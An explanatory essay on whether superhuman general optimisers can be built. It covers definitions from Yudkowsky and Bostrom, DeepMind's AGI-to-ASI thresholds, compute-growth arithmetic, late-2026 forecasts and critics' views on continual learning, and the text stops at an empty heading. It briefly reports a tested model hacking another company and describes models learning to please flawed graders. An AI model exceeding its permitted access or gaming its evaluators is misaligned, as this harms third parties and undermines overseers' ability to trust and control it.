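# Whether humans can build superhuman general optimisers, and what is known about such systems

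## What an optimisation process is and which ones are feared

An optimisation process is any process that reliably pushes the world, or a design, towards outcomes that rank high by some criterion. Examples include cattle breeding, natural selection and the planning of a delivery route by software. A system that carries out such a process is called an optimiser. Nearly all optimisation processes are harmless. The feared exception is a hypothetical artificial optimiser that finds and carries out ways of reaching its goals better than any person or organisation can, in almost every field. Writers have worried about such a system since at least the middle of the twentieth century. They disagree about whether people can build it, how soon, and how much anyone could know beforehand about what it would do.

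In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) described an optimisation process as one that reliably hits tiny targets in an enormous space of possibilities. His example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that do run would serve a driver worse than the Corolla does. Some arrangements would be faster and safer cars, so an optimised result need not be the best one possible. Yudkowsky also proposed measuring an optimiser's power, in bits, by how rarely a random pick would do as well.

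The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in the comments under that essay that if any preferences are allowed, any behaviour can count as optimising something. Even a stone could be said to optimise for lying still. Yudkowsky answered that the label must help with prediction. Someone playing against Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can predict far more easily that it will win than which moves it will make. With a billiard shot, the only way to predict where the balls will stop is to work through the collisions. On this view, a system counts as an optimiser when its goal is a better guide to the outcome than its mechanism is, across a range of starting points.

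### Natural selection, a chess engine and a language-model agent

Natural selection ranks gene variants by how many copies they leave, and those that leave more become common. It searches over genomes by mutation and recombination, without foresight, and takes hundreds of generations to make much progress. It can act on the whole living world. Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that neither evolution nor human beings have consistent preferences, so calling them optimisation processes is an approximation. A population is not optimising anything if one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first.

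The chess engine Deep Blue scored board positions by how promising they were for its own side, searched through sequences of legal moves and replies, and played the move that led to the best score. It could act only on a chessboard.

The language-model agent is the newest of the three and the hardest to describe in these terms. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, observing the results as it goes. To turn a language model into an agent, engineers write software that gives the model a task, runs the commands it produces and feeds back the results until the task is finished. Part of the search is visible, as the agent tries a repair, reads the error message and tries something else. Its reach depends on what its operators connect it to. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and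 colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists recent cases in which AI systems translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. The reach can also exceed what the operators intended. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that a model under test at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

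It is much less clear what such an agent ranks, and by what standard. Deep Blue's programmers built its scoring function and could read it. A user's instruction gives an agent its task, but whatever makes it choose one action over another is encoded in billions of numerical settings that no one wrote by hand.

The three also differ in breadth. A narrow system performs well in one kind of task, as Deep Blue did. A general system performs well across many kinds, including ones it was not built for. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same distinction among animals: a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither could work out how to build the other's structure. Natural selection produced both animals and all other life, so it is very general, but it is also very slow. Humans are general and fast, and they pass on what they learn through language and writing, so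 their inventions accumulate. A language-model agent is plainly broader than a chess engine, but how much broader is disputed.

### The training process and the network it produces

With modern AI the word "optimiser" has two possible referents, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to the other.

One is the training method. Gradient descent runs a network on examples, measures its error, slightly adjusts each of the network's numbers in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Reinforcement learning similarly adjusts a network so that its behaviour earns more of a numerical reward. These methods are clearly optimisers. Their criterion is the error or the reward, their search space is the set of possible settings of the network, and they act only on the network itself.

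The other candidate is the finished network. Training does not determine whether the network learns to search for actions that serve some objective or learns a large collection of habits that do the job without any search. Researchers call a network that learns to search in this way a learned optimiser.

Natural selection is an optimiser that has already produced other optimisers, human brains, which is why Yudkowsky calls humans "optimized optimizers". Selection favours efficient replicators, but people want many other things. An optimiser can also be far simpler than what it makes. The rule "mutate, recombine, reproduce" fits on one line, yet it produced animals as complex as cats. Gradient descent is also a short piece of mathematics, and it produces some of the most intricate objects engineers have ever made.

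Deep Blue illustrates why the levels should be kept separate. In an exchange with the AI researcher Shane Legg, Yudkowsky argued that it is a mistake to compare Kasparov's effort with that of Deep Blue's programmers. Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue itself, he argued, and the programmers with something like natural selection. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote the 2026 report, in which Genewein and colleagues give a similar warning about AIXI, a mathematical ideal of the strongest possible agent. They point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method. A fair comparison with a finished model would require first giving AIXI the same training data.

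### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

The idea of the feared system predates this technology. In 1951, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser, 2012).

The version that lasted came from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion"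 would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good raised an alarm about the ultraintelligent machine, but his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes his forecast that such a machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century, but none had appeared by the century's end.

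In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) still used "superintelligence" for the machine he hoped to see built, but told readers that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He explained why in a 2008 essay. People can argue forever about whether a machine is really intelligent, but the answer doesn't affect how dangerous it is. If a merely mechanical program outputs a sequence of actions that wipes out humanity, "you are still dead". A program with little ability to steer the future can't do much harm or much good, whatever it is called. The 2004 paper also gives an example of how a powerful process might go wrong. An AI trained to make humans smile could end up with a goal best satisfied by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

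The new label carries the assumption that the process acts on the outside world. A program that tries thousands of wing shapes in a simulated wind tunnel is a capable optimiser, but it only raises a number inside the simulator. The process Yudkowsky fears would need a model of the outside world and some means of acting in it.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, returned to the older word in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition, as Wikipedia gives it, covers any intellect that thinks far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Fritz does not qualify, because it beats people only at chess. Wilks (2019) complained that Bostrom called AI dangerous without examining its methods in any detail, but recognised that the definition needs many domains because computers have long outdone people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

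Bostrom's definition concerns performance on cognitive tasks, while Yudkowsky's concerns effects on the world. Yudkowsky himself distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, writing that a man who loses his limbs has less optimisation power but is no less intelligent. A machine might therefore meet Bostrom's definition and still be unable to do very much, and some sceptics base their whole case on that possibility.

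### The thresholds in the DeepMind report

Neither definition makes clear whether the machine has to outperform the best living chemist, for example, or the whole chemical industry. Genewein and colleagues define the required level more precisely than most.

They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things, since current models already are, though these models are not yet general enough to count as AGI. They use ASI (artificial superintelligence) to mean a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. This definition excludes DeepMind's own AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. A single ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which is partly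 why they compare it with groups of people.

By the report's numerical standard, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years, so the system would have to beat the output of an entire research field in about a year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, the human standard would keep rising as people acquired better tools, and in the extreme case the experts could win by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. The report considers but does not adopt a stricter test, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference. A system that performs at expert level in every area, but no higher, falls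 between AGI and ASI.

Others set a lower bar than DeepMind's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has petitioned for a halt to superintelligence development, requires only that the system significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Checking DeepMind's bar directly would require assembling twenty thousand experts for a decade and denying them every tool made after 2010, so in practice any verdict would have to rest on indirect evidence.

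### Three questions in one

"Nobody knows how to build a superhuman general optimiser" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that no such system exists, which few people dispute. CBS News reported in September 2026 that superintelligence "hasn't been achieved".

It can also mean that known methods would not produce one with any amount of computing power and time. Someone can accept that no such system exists and still think known methods are enough to build one. Genewein and colleagues describe four possible routes from AGI to ASI: scaling up, new paradigms, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI. Only a new paradigm requires, by definition, something researchers do not yet have. But all four routes start from AGI, so the question also covers whether known methods could produce AGI.

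Or it can mean that the makers would not understand what they had made. A process can build something without understanding it, as natural selection did with human brains. Yudkowsky listed trying out AI designs until a few work, without necessarily knowing why they do, as one way to bring about a disaster. Understanding can also mean different things. According to the DeepMind report, an AI, unlike a brain, comes with its full algorithmic description, its code. Deep Blue's programmers had its code too, but they could not have predicted its next move without running it. They did know its goal, which the makers of a trained network may not.

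There are three broad positions on these questions. The first is that superhuman general systems are within reach. A prominent proponent is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project. His group has put superintelligence one to ten years away, and he expects future AIs to be "much smarter and harder to understand". The second is that present methods lack something essential. In line with this view, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. People in the third camp doubt that greater intelligence would bring the feared power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal technology", which Genewein and colleagues take to mean that its effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and will arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. The table outlines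 each position, though people who hold the same position differ on the details.

| Position | Has anyone built such a system? | Would known methods produce one, given more computing power and time? | Would its makers understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman general systems are within reach | No, but it may be close | Probably, perhaps within ten years | Not with present techniques |
| Present methods lack something essential | No, and today's systems are far from it | No, it would take new ideas | Hard to say before anyone has a design |
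| Greater intelligence would not bring the feared power | No | Perhaps, but its effects would arrive slowly | Perhaps only in part, but people would have time to learn and adapt |

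## The case that superhuman general systems are within reach

People who think superhuman general systems are within reach argue that the inputs to AI development are growing very quickly and that there are several ways to turn those inputs into greater ability. They do not usually claim to know how intelligence works, but they argue that progress so far has not required a theory of it. In November 2026 some of them concluded that such a system could arrive within about a year.

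### The growth of effective compute

The usual measure of the inputs is effective compute: the computing power available, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. If a better training method reaches the same result with a third of the calculations, the effect is the same as owning three times as many chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three yearly rates. The amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year, judging by how much calculation it takes to match AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of 2012. Multiplied together, the three rates give:

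1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year. At that rate, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. After those ten years, companies could run more copies of an AI system than there are people for every copy they can run today.

They consider the estimate conservative, and it is at the lower end of published figures. But they also warn that the uncertainties in the three rates compound. One estimate they cite for modern AI models has algorithms improving sixfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the product of the three rates to 22.5. If investment stopped growing instead, the product would fall to 4.5. After ten years, the results under those two assumptions would differ by a factor of nearly ten million. Investment can't keep growing at its present rate for that long anyway, because ten years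 at 2.5 times a year would multiply it by about 9,500, to many times the output of the world economy.

AI would still become much cheaper if investment slowed. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that uses $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. That would make the abilities of today's best systems available to almost anyone, but it would not by itself give those systems new abilities.

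The argument reaches superintelligence only if more effective compute produces greater ability. Nobody knows how much greater, and Genewein and colleagues say a definitive answer is impossible. Suppose each equal step up in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability then rises by one step a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. If ability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, it would also grow tenfold a year. Scaling laws, formulas relating a network's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, have predicted improvements well over limited ranges, though simple versions break down in some cases.

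### Four routes past the human level

Genewein and colleagues think that if AI reached the level of a median human, progress would be unlikely to level off there, at least if one counts the combined ability of many AI systems working together. A digital system can run faster on better chips. Its owners can copy it exactly, memories included, and one copy can pass on what it has learned to the rest. People cannot do any of this, so each increase in computing power widens the gap. Their report describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence that use these advantages in different ways, and developers can pursue all four at once.

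Scaling means larger models, more data and more computing power. One argument for it is that intelligence is largely search, so more computing power allows more search and therefore more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues accept this only in part, because brute-force search fails on almost any realistic problem, including chess, and most breakthroughs have come from searching more cleverly. But scaling can also mean running more and faster copies of the same system. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that the result would fall short of superintelligence if companies could run millions or billions of human-level systems at many times human speed. For them the question is whether money, natural resources and technology could sustain many more orders of magnitude of growth. Data is a nearer limit, since developers may use up the supply of high-quality text later this decade. Training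 today's systems on AI-generated text can degrade them, and it is unclear whether AGI-level systems would have the same problem.

Millions of copies would also have to work together, which the collective route addresses. A fully automated company could split a problem among specialised agents to get around the limits of each one, such as how much text it can consider at a time. Agents could also coordinate through markets, using prices and auctions, without anyone designing the whole system. The collective route is modelled on human organisations, which solve problems that none of their members could solve alone. But Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that ten people working together achieve less than ten times what one person achieves alone. AI agents that share memories might lose less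 to coordination, but researchers understand very little about how abilities emerge in large groups of agents.

A change of paradigm would replace today's networks or training methods with something quite different, such as hardware modelled on neurons. Genewein and colleagues consider this route nearly impossible to forecast. They expect researchers to turn to it if improvements to current methods run out.

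In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up AI research, and the resulting better systems speed it up further. The effect depends on the kind of growth this produces. In exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, the level x has a constant percentage growth rate, so every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with x. If dx/dt = kx², for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x becomes infinite at a finite date, the "singularity" of popular writing. No physical system reaches that point, because real systems run into limits and the curve bends into an S. We don't know where it would bend for AI research, because there is no precedent to fit a model to. Growth might taper off quickly or continue far past human level.

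### Growing a system without understanding it

The case also needs a reason to think present methods can reach AGI. A natural objection is that nobody can build a superhuman mind without understanding how minds work.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the lack of a theory of intelligence is no evidence that superhuman AI is far off. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Gradient descent, which produced the AI field's recent successes, doesn't require understanding either. Engineers set up the training, and the network develops abilities that nobody designed, so people often say that developers grow these systems rather than build them.

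The analogy with evolution refutes the objection that building intelligence requires understanding it, because one case of intelligence arising without understanding is enough. It is much weaker evidence about how much computing power the job would take, or when anyone could finish it. Evolution needed more than three billion years and the whole living world, and no laboratory could repeat that. A selection effect also makes it hard to infer from our existence how difficult it was for evolution to produce intelligence, because anyone who asks must live on a planet where it succeeded, even if it failed on nearly every other planet where life arose.

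Gradient descent might need far less computation than evolution did, because each of its steps is calculated, while mutations are random. It can also start from an enormous written record of human thought. But it improves whatever its developers chose to measure, whereas evolution tested organisms in the real world on everything that affected their survival. The computation evolution used could therefore be either too high or too low as an estimate of what gradient descent would need.

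The recent history of AI is better evidence on timing. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements, and only a little to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning while a model is in use, and the software that turns models into agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he found that all four still worked and that progress had outpaced his numerical forecasts. If past progress came mainly from small steps, the next stage may not need a great discovery, though this is an extrapolation and small improvements can run out.

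Genewein and colleagues also cautiously put forward a theoretical argument. Training a large network to predict internet text can be seen as approximating an ideal predictor, one that could learn any computable pattern. The theory suggests that adding planning to such a predictor would produce a general agent. They therefore see some reason to think that developers could push current methods to superintelligence without meeting a fundamental barrier. They call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and allow that serious shortcomings may soon emerge.

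The same report qualifies the claim that no idea is missing. It describes a "relatively broad consensus" that today's approach is insufficient for human-level AGI. In this approach, developers train a large network on human data, tune it in several further stages and then freeze its weights, so the finished model does not go on learning from experience. Researchers are trying to add continual learning, much longer working memory and more reliable decision-making. Genewein and colleagues class these as extensions of current methods rather than new paradigms, because large groups of researchers are already working on them with the most powerful models. That effort is a reason for optimism, but a large field can work on a problem for a long time without solving it. People who hold this view can reasonably claim that researchers know what to look for, but whether they will find it soon is uncertain.

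### What forecasters expected in November 2026

Several prominent forecasts moved sharply in November 2026, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives new dates from Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's report, calculated what its finding would imply if the acceleration continued. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his view as a private citizen to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted a fourth forecast on X, which ETV Bharat reported in *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

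| Forecaster | What would arrive | When, or how likely | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | "Top-expert-dominating AI": better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Forecast alongside the superhuman researcher |
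| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, by a "naive extrapolation" to which she attaches no probability | The acceleration compounds |
| Paul Christiano, to Patel | AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling | About one in three within a year | Developers do not slow down |
| Alexandr Wang, in ETV Bharat | Superintelligence, loosely AI that outperforms people in every field | "Very close", with no figure | The industry stays on its "default path" |

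These forecasts concern different kinds of systems. A superhuman AI researcher could take over AI research while remaining weak at other work. The top-expert-dominating system is general, but it is measured against the best individual expert, whereas DeepMind measures superintelligence against a very large group of experts. Many top-expert-dominating systems working together might meet DeepMind's threshold, though the forecast doesn't require it. Christiano's forecast sets a different kind of high bar, which concerns whether people could still compete at all.

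#### The AI Futures Project

The group's forecasts had been getting earlier since the spring. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) considered an easier milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for reaching it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast in the group, at the time gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, the whole group expected one in 2027.

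Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates more than a year apart. Extending the recent trend in research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from AI developers' reports of how much the tools speed up their work gave mid-2028. Projecting Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027.

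The earliest date, February 2027, came from the group's full model, which had just made a poor prediction. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much by November as METR's report implied. To produce the new date, the group kept only the simulated histories that matched the report and looked at what happened next in them. This is a legitimate way to use new evidence, but it relies on histories that were rare in the model's simulations. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in the model but could not reach strong conclusions. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any error would overturn the main conclusions.

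#### Cotra, Christiano and Wang

Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much researchers' effective labour has increased. The ability of AI systems depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the extra speed came only from algorithms, they must have been improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings her estimate to roughly ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. If people at Anthropic already do ten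 days' work in one, and each improvement in AI raises that number again, superintelligence follows within a year. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the equal weighting. If experiments were the tighter constraint, labour would have to rise even more to explain the same doubling, but extra labour would then do less to speed up future progress.

Christiano relies more on recent progress in mathematics than on a calculation. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told a Toronto audience that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than had been made in the previous decade. He thinks AI could advance machine learning in the same way, because the field resembles mathematics and companies are putting far more money and effort into automating it. He acknowledged that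 machine learning is messier and more constrained by computing power. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years, and he thinks it is reasonably likely to continue for another ten years.

His figure of one in three is a personal judgement. In the first of his Toronto lectures, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he said that any number for the chance of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to derive it from. The same must be true of any estimate of the chance of superintelligence, which is also unprecedented.

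Wang's argument also begins with mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician had just announced a proof, made with the company's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. According to ETV Bharat, Wang thinks AI research is much less intellectually demanding than such a proof, so what AI now lacks is knowledge of particular fields, context and practical know-how. But context and practical know-how may be the slowest things to acquire, because a mathematician can check a proof on paper, while a company often learns whether a research direction was good only after months of experiments. Wang also heads a laboratory devoted to superintelligence, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that it is near. Even so, he said that "this path is not inevitable".

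#### Disagreement among people who take the evidence seriously

Automating AI research would not necessarily make progress keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to see full automation soon as much more likely, but continued acceleration after that as only moderately more likely, because the feedback from AI improving AI research would have to sustain itself even with a fixed amount of computing power.

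Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed on this point in a conversation published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thought companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and expected a large acceleration to follow. Erdil gave a self-sustaining software explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. He was not persuaded that better AI alone, with the same chips and without much new data, could keep multiplying progress through many orders of magnitude. Both still agreed that society needs a plan, since even Erdil's figure is high for an event of that size.

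The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case rather than a possibility.

### How independent the forecasts are

The four forecasts are not independent judgements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. In November 2026, Mother Jones described the people who worry most about AI takeover as a "small world" and noted that Cotra and Christiano are married. Cotra works at METR, and her essay thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. The AI Futures Project's update uses a simple model by Davidson as one of its methods. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

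They also share evidence. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest influence on their new dates, and Cotra considers it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the published report, so outsiders cannot check it. If the report is wrong, both forecasts will have to move to later dates. Christiano's view rests partly on other evidence, such as the results in mathematics, and Wang does not belong to the same circle of nonprofits.

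Replies to this criticism mostly address the evidence rather than the friendships. Lifland and colleagues can point to their other methods, although several of these also start from Anthropic's figures or METR's estimate. METR told Mother Jones that it takes no money from AI laboratories and considers it extremely important to minimise pressure from professional and social connections. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), Mowshowitz argued that METR had only confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying in public, so people should have changed their minds months earlier. His argument makes the forecasts less dependent on a single document, but they still rely on what the companies say.

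Track records offer a way to check forecasts that doesn't depend on forecasters' social ties. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. This counts against the assumption that anyone who predicts fast progress must be exaggerating. It is weaker support for a forecast of superintelligence within a year, because the progress Todd scored did not include an intelligence explosion.

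Progress in 2025 was slower overall than the AI Futures Project had predicted. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published that year, described progress year by year up to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable parts had come true at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. In November the group estimated that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Both findings can be true, because the first covers progress across many measures and the second covers how much AI contributes to research. Together they mean that the case for 2027 depends more on a recent acceleration than on a long run of accurate predictions.

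Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Ramez Naam, a critic of these forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts predict, and that the gap is growing. Anthropic has not released comparable data, so this evidence cannot show whether it is an exception.

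We may not know by the end of 2027 whether these forecasts were right. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that companies do not slow down, but both want them to. The AI Futures Project favours an industry-wide pause, and Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets from being stolen. If companies followed that advice, the absence of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027 would not show that the forecasts were wrong.

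## The case that present methods lack something essential

Several researchers think that more computing power will not turn today's language models into superhuman general systems. They accept that the models are useful and expect somebody to build human-level AI eventually, but they disagree about what is missing. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, think the models lack the ability to keep learning after training. François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize for tests of AI reasoning, emphasises the ability to learn new tasks from little data. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the models lack an understanding of the physical world, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks they lack reliability.

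These critics are closer to the DeepMind report than talk of "dead ends" suggests. In that report, Genewein and colleagues also list continual learning, very long contexts and robust decision-making among the missing abilities. The two sides disagree over whether developers can add these abilities to existing networks or have to start from something else.

### Learning on the job

Developers freeze a language model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before they release it, so the released model can take in new information only through its context, the text it is working from. It can follow a correction for the rest of a session, but the next session starts from the same weights, without the correction.

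Karpathy said in an October 2025 interview that companies could not yet use agents as they use interns, partly because "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it" (excerpted in Willison, 2025).

Developers could keep training a model while it works, but this can erode its other skills because a network stores many skills in the same weights. Gradient descent reduces the error only on the examples it is given, so training only on examples from one firm's accounts department can make the model's French worse without raising the error being measured. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit it in ordinary training by mixing examples of many kinds, but examples from a job arrive one after another. Continued training also poses practical problems, because one set of weights may serve millions of customers, and a model that keeps changing is no longer the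 one its developers tested for safety.

Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast interview with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, he said language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and called forgetting "totally curable". The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but a system of that size is still a target. They want to use the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that repeatedly resets a few of a network's least-used units so that the network stays able to learn. Keeping a network able to learn is a different problem from stopping it from forgetting old skills.

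Sutton and Javed also argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only have approximations of the world, which it must keep updating. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often the agent must update them. Companies already replace their models with newly trained ones, and much of what a new employee has to learn about a firm might fit in a few long documents.

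Genewein and colleagues give roughly this reply. Engineers can store records of past work outside the model, and software can add the relevant ones to its context as needed. Genewein and colleagues think such retrieval could serve as a virtually unlimited working memory that can change as the work goes on, while tools such as code interpreters handle steps that require precision. LeCun answers, in an interview covered by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步*, that such additions sit outside the model and do not change how it learns.

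He is right about that, but it may not matter. If an agent does as well in its sixth month as an experienced employee, its employer won't care where the experience is stored. Current agents are still some way from this. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes present-day continual learning as text files and increasingly complex software that feeds them to the model, and criticises Claude's memory feature for relating a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Notes work well for facts, such as how a client likes its invoices, but less well for skills that people find hard to put into words. Nobody knows how much professional work depends on such skills.

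### Why rewards work best where there is a checker

Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's skills, but it needs a checker to score the model's attempts, and some successful attempts to reward. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in a thousand tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is about 63%. Making that many tries is practical if a program can check each one in seconds.

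Software tests can check code automatically. Mathematicians can use Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic has cut the Lean version of the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Reading the longer version at one line a second would take about 200 days without sleep.

A business strategy is hard to score because it may produce only one result after a year, and luck will have affected that result. Developers can ask people or another model to grade proposals instead, but people are slow, and a model can learn to please a flawed grader without doing the job well. Genewein and colleagues list this "evaluation problem" among the possible bottlenecks to superintelligence. Developers would need plentiful, accurate scores for general ability, including ability above the human level, where human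 graders may no longer tell good work from bad.

The limits of training on checkable tasks would matter less if the resulting skills carried over to everything else. According to Pathways AI, a great deal of effort to achieve this has had little success so far, and even within software engineering the models' judgement in many areas is worse than an intern's. Karpathy's more recent comments are consistent with this. ilSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* reported that he said in October 2026 that the benefits of AI are clearest where people can express the work as goals, tools and results that they can check.

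Sutton has suggested a way to do without an outside checker. In a July 2026 interview for the Chinese outlet Yicai (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), he said that an infant works on one small problem after another, getting bored and moving on when it has nothing more to learn from the current one. An agent that could measure its own learning progress might treat that progress as a reward. But a good measure of progress may be almost as hard to design as a good checker.

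### Learning from few examples

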